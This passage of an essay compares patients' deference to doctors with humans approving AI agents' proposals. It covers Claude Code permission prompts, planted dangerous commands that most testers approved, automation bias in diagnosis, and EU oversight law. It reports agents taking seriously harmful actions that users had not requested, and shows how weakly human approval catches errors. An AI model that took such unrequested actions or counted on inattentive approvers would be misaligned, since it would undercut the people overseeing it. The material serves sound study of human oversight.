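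The main results of the Cochrane review do not include an overall figure for how decision aids affected which option people chose. An average across 71 different decisions would mean little, but researchers can look at one decision at a time. *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice* covers 19 trials with 12,781 men. The aids may have made no difference to whether men discussed screening with their doctor or to what they decided. Some men may have moved towards screening and others away from it, leaving the total unchanged, but the result gives no sign that the aids had much influence.

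The men at the veterans' prostate clinics had all received one of two decision aids (Scherr 2017, *Empowering Patients as Decision Makers*). The newer, more patient-centred aid increased their interest in surveillance and their wish to take part in the decision. But the urologist's recommendation determined treatment whichever aid they had read, and patients in both groups were fairly passive in the recordings.

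Most of the urologists had also explained the treatments thoroughly, so these men had enough information. An aid can help a man realise that he would hate to be incontinent, but this won't affect the urologist's advice unless he mentions it or she asks.

### Helping patients say what they want first

*Effects of decision aids for menorrhagia on treatment choices, health outcomes, and costs* (Kennedy, Sculpher, Coulter and colleagues, 2002) reports a British trial that tested information with and without help in forming a preference. The participants were 894 women with heavy menstrual bleeding, recruited at six hospitals. One group had usual care. Two groups received a booklet and video six weeks before seeing a gynaecologist, and in one of these groups a research nurse also interviewed each woman just before the appointment to help her work out what she preferred. The table shows the outcomes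 over the next two years.

| Before the appointment | Had a hysterectomy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 48% | $2,751 |
| Booklet and video | 48% | $2,026 |
| Booklet, video and interview | 38% | $1,566 |

According to *A multicentre randomised controlled trial assessing the costs and benefits* (Kennedy, Sculpher and colleagues, 2003), the booklet and video made women more likely to have a treatment preference after the consultation, but only the interview changed which treatments they had. Women in the interview group were also less likely to want a hysterectomy, so their treatment changed in line with their wishes. They were later more satisfied than the usual-care group with their chance to take part and with the results of treatment, although their general health was no better.

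This is the best evidence from any of these remedies that patients' own views changed their treatment. It isn't conclusive, because the nurses may have made surgery sound less attractive, and a lower hysterectomy rate doesn't show that the right women avoided the operation. Kennedy and colleagues could have tested this by checking whether the interview made treatment depend more on each woman's priorities.

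Sending the doctor a note about the patient's preference seems to do much less. Mass General's *Optimizing Decision Aids About Surgery for Hip or Knee Osteoarthritis* describes a trial with 1,911 patients and eight surgeons. Before each visit, some of the surgeons received a written report of the patient's treatment preference, main goal and physical limitations. Six months later, 74 percent of patients said they had received the treatment they preferred, and the reports had made no measurable difference. Ninety percent of the reports reached the surgeons, but interviews with them suggested that they made little use of the reports.

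Even the 74 percent is hard to interpret, because the researchers compared treatment with what patients wanted a week after seeing the surgeon. Before the visit, more than a third had no clear preference. Afterwards only about a tenth were unsure, and many of the rest may have adopted the surgeon's view. A report also can't convey a preference the patient hasn't formed yet, whereas the British nurses helped women form one.

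Speaking first may matter most for patients who want less treatment. In the Dutch study of advanced pancreatic cancer, Graus and colleagues found that doctors' preferences largely matched those of patients who later wanted chemotherapy, but far less often those of patients who later preferred comfort care. They suggest that doctors may lean towards action or find comfort care harder to discuss. Some of the mismatch may come from which patients were included, since doctors were unlikely to offer the aid to people who clearly needed only comfort care.

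A patient who states a preference still depends on the doctor to use it, as the German experiment with late advice showed. Angela Fagerlin, who worked on the prostate studies, says in *Urologists and radiation oncologists often differ in prostate cancer treatment recommendations* (Clarke, 2023) that doctors should ask about a man's life before recommending anything. A truck driver, for example, can't easily stop for a toilet if treatment leaves him incontinent.

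### Using an aid during the visit

Doctors can also go through a decision aid with the patient in the consulting room. Knudsen, Søndergaard and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of patient decision aids used pre-consult or in-consult*, looked at the 36 Cochrane trials that had measured communication. Twenty-one tested aids that patients used before the visit, and 15 tested aids used during it.

When patients used a decision aid beforehand, 68.6 percent discussed the decision with their clinician, compared with 50.2 percent under usual care. Patients' ratings of how far the decision was shared did not detectably improve. When doctors used an aid during the visit, observers' OPTION-12 scores rose by 12.1 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 16.2), similar to the gains after training.

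Knudsen and colleagues think decision aids may work better during the visit than before it, but no trial has compared the two directly. Researchers mostly asked patients about the aids used beforehand and had observers score those used during the visit. Many of the aids used beforehand dealt with screening, while those used during the visit mostly dealt with treatment. Six of the 15 trials of aids used during visits had a high risk of bias, compared with one of the other 21.

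I also expect that using a decision aid during the consultation raises an OPTION score almost automatically, because the aid prompts the doctor to list the options with their benefits and harms, whatever she then recommends. Patients might gain more from thinking about an aid at home and then going through it with the doctor, a combination that Knudsen and colleagues want researchers to test.

### Encouraging questions and objections

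A question prompt list suggests things a patient might ask. *Effectiveness of question prompt list interventions for patients with cancer*, a meta-analysis, includes nine trials that counted patients' questions. In these trials, the lists increased the number of questions by 0.24 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.48). If patients usually ask ten questions, with a standard deviation of six, that is one or two more. The effect was clear only when the lists came with instructions. Patients' opinions of the communication didn't detectably change.

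Ramlakhan, Dhanani and colleagues (2023) add in *Optimizing the design and implementation of question prompt lists* that clinicians tend to give more and better information to patients who have such lists. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the answers changed anyone's treatment. Most patients in Adams's survey were also already willing to ask questions.

Scherr's team tried to teach men to do more than ask questions in prostate consultations. The team watched recordings of consultations, listed common communication problems and had actors perform them on video. A narrator explained what the patient could have done, and the actors replayed the scene with the patient doing it and the doctor responding well. The team randomly assigned men who were about to have a biopsy to receive a decision aid either alone or with the video.

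The video made men more confident about asking for a referral and expressing personal concerns, and more likely to plan practical steps such as taking notes. It did not make them more confident about seeking information or speaking assertively. Scherr measured these outcomes before the men met their doctors, so the results don't show whether they spoke up or had different treatment.

Building patients' confidence may be the wrong aim if they mainly fear the consequences of disagreeing, because a patient can't learn from a video how his own doctor will react. The doctor could tell him, "I may have misjudged what suits you, and I won't mind if you'd rather do something else."

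Direct trials of this kind of permission are hard to find. Telling people that the choice was theirs wasn't enough in the knee experiment. But patients can know the choice is theirs and still worry about offending the doctor, so an explicit promise not to take offense might help more.

### A second specialist

A second opinion from someone with different training can show that the first recommendation wasn't the only reasonable one. *Two Specialists, Two Recommendations* (Delaney, Sisco-Taylor and colleagues, 2022) studied men with early prostate cancer who saw both a urologist and a radiation oncologist. Each doctor could recommend more than one treatment. According to Clarke, urologists recommended surgery to 79 percent of the men and radiotherapy to about a third. Radiation oncologists recommended surgery to 57 percent and radiotherapy to 68 percent. The two specialists agreed completely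 for only about a third of the men.

These doctors ran a joint clinic and seemed to respect each other, so specialists who work separately may disagree even more. A man whose doctors disagree can't simply do as he is told, which gives his own values a better chance to matter, but he may just follow the doctor he trusts more. Fifty-nine percent of the men had a treatment that both doctors recommended, and 35 percent had a treatment that only one doctor recommended. Those figures don't show how the men chose, and *Two Specialists, Two Recommendations* ends by calling for research on that question.

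Some surgeons admit that their training biases them towards surgery and advise the patient to see a radiation oncologist. Fagerlin told Clarke that this honesty made patients trust the surgeon more, often so much that they didn't see the oncologist. A clinic that books both appointments from the start would avoid that problem.

A second adviser can also add to the pressure for treatment. In Ontario, about half of men with prostate cancer that had not spread saw a radiation oncologist before starting treatment. *The effect of selection and referral biases* compares them with similar men who did not. Eighty-three percent of those who saw one had active treatment, compared with 58 percent of the others, and the gap was wider among men with low-risk cancers. Men who already wanted treatment may have been more likely to seek the referral, so the second consultation may not have caused the whole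 difference. Still, a man considering surveillance may learn little from two doctors who disagree only about how to treat him.

### Changing a whole hospital

SHARE TO CARE, a programme at the university hospital in Kiel, Germany, combined several of these remedies. At least 80 percent of the doctors in each department had to complete training that included feedback on videos of their own consultations. The hospital produced online aids for 80 decisions, encouraged patients to ask three standard questions, and trained nurses to help patients decide.

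Scheibler, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Patient-reported effects of hospital-wide implementation of shared decision-making*, surveyed patients before and after the programme. Across 14 departments, the share who felt well involved in decisions rose from 71.8 to 77.8 percent. The study had no control group, and the response rate fell from 65 to 48 percent, so the small improvement could have other causes. Three of the researchers had co-founded the company behind the programme.

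*Clinical and Cost-Effectiveness of Shared Decision Making* (2026) uses insurance records to look for changes in care, comparing patients from Kiel's neurology department with similar patients from 47 other German hospitals. Hospital admissions, emergency admissions, scans and total costs all fell relative to the other hospitals, but all these differences could be due to chance. The follow-up year also coincided with the start of the pandemic.

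The researchers had planned to examine treatment for a set of preference-sensitive conditions, but no patient in their sample had one, so their results can't show whether the programme made treatment depend more on what patients wanted. Fewer admissions would save money, but a cautious patient might reasonably want more scans.

### Time, effort and unwilling patients

These remedies take less of the doctor's time than many doctors fear. In the Cochrane review, using a decision aid during the visit added 1.5 minutes on average, and using one beforehand made no detectable difference to the visit's length. Question lists didn't detectably lengthen cancer consultations either. The Kiel programme cost about €122 per patient, mostly for developing and maintaining the decision aids. In the British trial, the nurse interviews saved more money than they cost because women had fewer operations.

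Patients may spend much longer on a decision aid. The arthritis trial compared a 12-page aid with a longer one, either a 45-minute video or a 50-page booklet. Among patients who said they had finished their aid, knowledge scores before the visit averaged 90 percent with the short aid and 79 percent with the long one. Some patients may also find medical terms overwhelming when they read an aid alone.

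Some people don't want to make the decision. *Development and Application of a Quality Assessment Tool* (Josfeld, Zieglowski and colleagues, 2023) mentions cancer patients who would rather have a doctor they trust decide. The Cochrane reviewers count a fall in the number of passive patients as a benefit, but it doesn't benefit people who would rather delegate. Decision aids didn't detectably increase regret on average, though the average could hide a few people who found choosing painful.

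A doctor can make the final choice for such patients and still ask what matters to them, as many Americans in the national survey wanted. An interview like the British one could help with that.

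## Human approval of proposals made by AI systems

People who use AI agents have formal authority, much as patients do. An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal by taking actions, such as editing files or running commands. Many agents ask a person for permission before they act. That person may know little about the subject or be a trained professional, so the difference in knowledge is sometimes smaller than the gap between a patient and a surgeon.

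### How often programmers say yes

In its manual mode, Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks the user to approve each command before running it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents before starting work.

A plan describes what programmers will get, and they know more about that than the agent does. Plans are also much rarer than prompts, which can number in the hundreds each day. Some rejections are probably requests for changes, but programmers seem to use their authority when a proposal concerns their own aims.

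Sixty-two percent of users have at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. The 97 percent therefore covers only the prompts that users still see.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. That share rises with experience, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people who have used it around ten times. Anthropic thinks experienced users have stopped checking every step and started watching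 for problems. They may also be setting harder tasks, which go wrong more often.

None of these figures measures how well reviewers tell good proposals from bad ones, because careful and careless reviewers can have the same approval rate. To measure that, someone has to include a proposal known to be bad without telling the reviewers.

### One dangerous command

In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers used Claude Code in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. They refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

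If the testers approved ordinary prompts as often as real users do, their discrimination was about 11 percentage points (97 minus 86), lower than the 17 points of the careless reviewer in the earlier worked example. After 50 prompts it would be about 2 points, so their approval would be almost no help in judging whether a command was safe.

The testers had no real project at risk, which may have made them careless, although they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing manual approval with auto mode, in which a program checks each action. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic does not report how many safe commands auto mode blocked in this experiment, so its ability to tell safe commands from unsafe ones is unknown too.

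Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The programmer Simon Willison points out that auto mode still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands, but he agrees it is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps.

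Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. People are probably more alert when they see only a few prompts, but the testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

### Lay people and wrong answers

In a well-known puzzle, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people think of 10. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles like this in three experiments with 1,372 people. Some participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set up to give either the right answer or a wrong one.

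In the first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than people without it when its answer was right, and 15 points lower when its answer was wrong, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). AI Productivity reports that they followed right answers 92.7 percent of the time and wrong answers about 80 percent of the time. Their discrimination, the difference between those two rates, was about 13 points, close to that of the Claude Code testers. Ignorance can't fully explain why they accepted wrong answers, because anyone can check an answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle with a little arithmetic. Many participants probably didn't make the effort to check.

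Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions that they could decline to answer. The researchers had chosen questions that the AI would get wrong. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports the results:

| Condition | Said "I don't know" | Accuracy |
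|---|---|---|
| No AI | 44% | 27% |
| AI advice | 3% | 9% |
| AI advice, with money at stake | 8% | 16% |

Like the German experiments in which every patient received contrary advice, this one shows how people respond to bad proposals but not whether they treat good ones differently. Participants also could not have known that the AI was unusually bad at these questions, and following an assistant that is normally right can be sensible. But their confidence nearly doubled with AI advice, and hardly anyone still admitted to not knowing. An approver who is unsure can refuse a proposal until somebody shows that it is safe, which people who feel sure are unlikely to do.

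### Doctors and wrong diagnoses

Doctors have more knowledge they can use to resist an AI system's proposals. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions.

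Doctors offered error-free advice from ChatGPT chose the right leading diagnosis in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for those offered flawed advice. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases where its advice had no errors, it was right in only about 62 percent of the cases where the advice had errors. About 70 percent of the doctors chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Because every doctor had access to AI advice, the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

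*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared consultations with and without AI. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some of them with an AI assistant that suggested diagnoses during the conversation. The doctors' final list of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6 percent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 percent without it.

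During the consultations without AI help, the assistant still ran, hidden from the doctors, so the researchers knew what it would have suggested. When its main suggestion was wrong, 55.8 percent of the doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis, but so did 38.8 percent of those who couldn't. Hard cases mislead people and AI systems in similar ways, so much of the apparent obedience may be doctors making the same mistake independently. The remaining 17-point difference could be due to chance in such a small study, and one of the researchers works for the assistant's maker.

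The way an AI system presents its advice may matter a great deal. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and others received advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Only the radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were clearly more accurate than those without AI, by 12.2 percentage points. Those who saw a list usually adopted its first diagnosis even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, which discourages doctors from thinking of other diagnoses. But GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven cases per format, and not always the same ones, so a few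 unusual cases could explain part of the difference between formats.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear before they saw the AI's answer. They disagreed with it in 499 cases and switched to its answer in 79.2 percent of them. These switches led to the right diagnosis 95.9 percent of the time. When clinicians rejected the AI's answer, they were right 31.7 percent of the time.

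These figures also set a lower bound on how well the clinicians distinguished the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. If the AI was right every time a clinician rejected its answer and ended up wrong, the clinicians accepted 84 percent of its right answers and 33 percent of its wrong ones. If the AI was wrong in some of those cases, the clinicians did better than this.

| Who received the advice | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Discrimination |
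|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code testers | 97% (assumed) | 86% | 11 points |
| People solving puzzles | 93% | 80% | 13 points |
| Radiologists, list of five | 75–88% | 63–80% | −5 to 24 points |
| Radiologists, little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% | 51 to 65 points |
| Radiologists, step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% | 60 to 64 points |
| Clinicians who first disagreed about an ear | At least 84% | At most 33% | At least 52 points |

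The radiologists' ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was right, and their acceptance rates include cases where they would have reached the same diagnosis alone. Even so, doctors who think about one case at a time mostly seem to distinguish good advice from bad far better than people clicking through prompts. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, reports that people agree less often with incorrect advice than with correct advice, and that experts are harder to mislead.

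Even experts can be misled by AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. When later suggestions were wrong, even the very experienced radiologists rated only 45.5 percent of the mammograms correctly, compared with 82.3 percent when the suggestions were right.

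### When most proposals deserve approval

Programmers probably approve 97 percent of prompts because nearly all of the commands are safe, and skimming can then be reasonable. Suppose, as an invented example, that one command in 1,000 is dangerous, that reading a command carefully takes 10 extra seconds, and that careful reading raises the chance of catching a dangerous one from 14 to 50 percent. Reading 1,000 commands carefully then takes about 2.8 extra hours and catches 0.36 more dangerous commands on average. This is worth doing only if a dangerous command would cause the loss of more than about 7.7 hours of work. Deleting a customer database would, but overwriting a scratch file wouldn't.

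People can also do harm by refusing an AI's proposals. In the study of ear images, clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors after seeing the AI's answer and turned 46 correct diagnoses into wrong ones. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors looking for disease in the gullet disregarded correct AI suggestions in 16 percent of cases and got the diagnosis wrong. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists in Spitzer's experiment. Medical Economics reports research in which adding a human check made results worse where AI alone outperformed people.

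These are good reasons to trust a reliable AI system, but they don't make a person's approval a second check. Someone who approved everything would also be right nearly all the time, but would miss the rare errors that approval is supposed to catch.

### Can reviewers tell better proposals from worse ones?

Even experts find it hard to say which of two research projects is better, whereas a dangerous command is clearly bad and a diagnosis usually turns out to be right or wrong. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. To provide human judgments for comparison, ten safety researchers scored proposals written by an AI model, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

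In each of the test's 92 pairs of proposals, one researcher strongly preferred one of the two after discussion. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would share that preference 77 percent of the time, but they had picked out clear cases. When the researchers first scored proposals alone, they agreed on which was better only 53 percent of the time, which could be chance. Among strongly confident judgments made after discussion, agreement was 68 percent.

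Agreement isn't accuracy, but a simple model connects them. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better and that every researcher independently picks it with probability *p*. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If the researchers make mistakes independently, agreement of 77 percent implies that each is right about 87 percent of the time, and agreement of 53 percent implies about 62 percent. A reviewer who judged 62 percent of both good and bad proposals correctly would approve 62 percent of the good ones and 38 percent of the bad ones, a discrimination of 24 points. If the researchers tend to make the same mistakes, they are right less often than these figures imply.

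The recorded discussions show why they disagreed. In 17 percent of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, which more careful reading would prevent. In 23 percent, they had different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work. In another 21 percent, they gave different weight to qualities like importance and novelty, or combined them differently. In those cases, both could have been right by their own standards, like patients who weigh the same risks differently.

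The three experts in *InsightPro* (2026) agreed somewhat more. Their scores for 72 research ideas produced by AI systems had a correlation of 0.57. If the scores follow a bell curve, two such experts would rank a random pair of ideas the same way about 69 percent of the time. They agreed least on whether an idea was sound, which an approver would particularly want to know.

AI reviewers don't yet solve this problem. Scores from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched those of the *InsightPro* experts about as well as the experts' scores matched one another, except on soundness. Claude Fable 5, the best model Baig and colleagues tested in TASTE, chose the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time.

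### Which causes of deference carry over?

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal is more likely to rubber-stamp a proposal when she has many agents or the proposal is urgent. The Claude Code testers fit that prediction, since they refused fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. A user facing a permission prompt is also like a cancer patient offered only one treatment, because the prompt offers one command and refusing it delays the work. But a delay is much less serious than untreated cancer, and the user can tell the agent to try something else.

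Defaults may matter even more with AI systems than in medicine, because a company can change the default for all its users at once. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. Users can switch back, but those who don't change the setting no longer review each action.

People should be less afraid of causing offence when they refuse an AI system's proposal, because a program can't be insulted and they have no reason to expect worse treatment next time. None of these experiments measured that fear, but people who had only a chatbot to contradict still followed most of its wrong answers, so deference evidently doesn't depend on it. At work, employees may also fear offending someone else, such as a manager who bought the system and wants to know why they keep overruling it.

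A person supervising an AI agent may have to answer 50 proposals in one sitting, which no patient has to do. Gomes and McPeak, who write for Cursor, a maker of another coding agent, also think that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. Speed adds to the problem, because an agent can have its next command ready within seconds and then has to wait for the person to read it. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes, though they may have been busier to begin with.

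AI systems can also repeat one mistake across many users. Urologists and radiation oncologists often disagree, so a second opinion can reveal that a patient has a choice. Someone who asks the same AI model the same question may get the same error again. Experience may not help much either. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had doctors treat a series of fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly sorted into two types. The doctors could see from the results that both types responded equally well to the treatment, but still had trouble learning that the AI was wrong.

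Someone is more likely to catch a dangerous command when many people see it. If 20 people see the same command independently and each has a 13.6 percent chance of catching it, the chance that at least one of them does is about 95 percent. This protects the others only if the person who notices reports it and the AI system's maker fixes the problem quickly.

### Attempts to make approval more careful

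One remedy is to have people give their own answer before they see the AI's. The clinicians in the study of ear images did this and discriminated fairly well, but nobody in that study saw the AI's answer first, so the order may have made no difference. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which doctors benefited from suggestions they received before forming a hypothesis and gained very little from later ones. Answering first may therefore protect people from bad advice partly by making them resist all advice. It doesn't always have that effect, since the German psychiatric patients who stated a preference first were more likely to end up with the drug their doctor recommended. Answering first would also be impractical for a programmer who faces hundreds of commands a day.

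Planting errors is a good way to measure how well reviewers tell bad proposals from good ones. Anthropic changed only the text of a prompt, so nothing dangerous could run. An employer could test real reviewers the same way. Out of 20 planted errors, a reviewer who catches 14 percent would find about three and one who catches half would find about ten, a large enough difference to tell them apart. But neither Anthropic's experiment nor the trial in Pakistan tested whether people become more careful when they know that some errors are planted.

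The nearest evidence comes from Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people. Half could earn 20-cent bonuses and learned immediately whether each answer was right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, this raised the share of wrong advice people rejected from 20 to 42 percent. Because the money and the feedback came together, either could have caused the improvement.

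Warnings can help doctors too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors received ChatGPT's advice on six cases, and the advice contained errors in three of them. Some doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually is, along with a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three different AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others. They may have thought harder when the light was red, or they may have deferred to the light. If they deferred to it, the warnings would stop working whenever the rating models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

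Offering several options might give an approver a real choice. *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, by Altinger, Maher and colleagues, tested this on 402 American doctors in May 2024, using ordinary computer suggestions rather than AI. In one scenario, a doctor was about to prescribe an opioid for back pain when an alert suggested anti-inflammatory painkillers instead. In the other, a doctor planned to refer a patient with hip arthritis to a surgeon and could also try a new anti-inflammatory. The table shows how often doctors chose an alternative to the original plan.

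| Scenario | One alternative offered | Two or more offered |
|---|---|---|
| Opioid for back pain | 30.5% | 56.4% |
| Referral for hip surgery | 57.5% | 67.8% |
| Both | 44.0% | 62.1% |

Offering three or four alternatives had no more effect than offering two, although an influential earlier experiment had suggested that extra alternatives make doctors stick with their original plan. Altinger and colleagues designed every option to be reasonable, so they measured only acceptance and can't say whether the doctors made better choices. All the alternatives were anti-inflammatories, and a longer list of similar drugs may have made the alert more persuasive without giving the doctors a wider choice.

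The radiologists who followed wrong diagnoses from a list of five are another reason for caution. A list from one source can increase that source's influence, but options can also give people a real choice, as when a man with prostate cancer hears about surveillance as well as surgery. Programmers already seem willing to reject plans, so an AI agent could similarly offer them plans that differ in cost, risk or purpose.

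### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

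Under the original timetable, these duties were to apply from August 2026 to most high-risk systems and from August 2027 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

Article 14 gives the overseer formal authority but doesn't set a minimum share of errors that she must catch. The doctors in Pakistan were free to ignore ChatGPT and had trained in evaluating its output, but the planted errors still made them less accurate.

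The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each caught 13.6 percent of errors, as the Claude Code testers did, the two together would catch about 25 percent, or less if both tend to miss the same errors.
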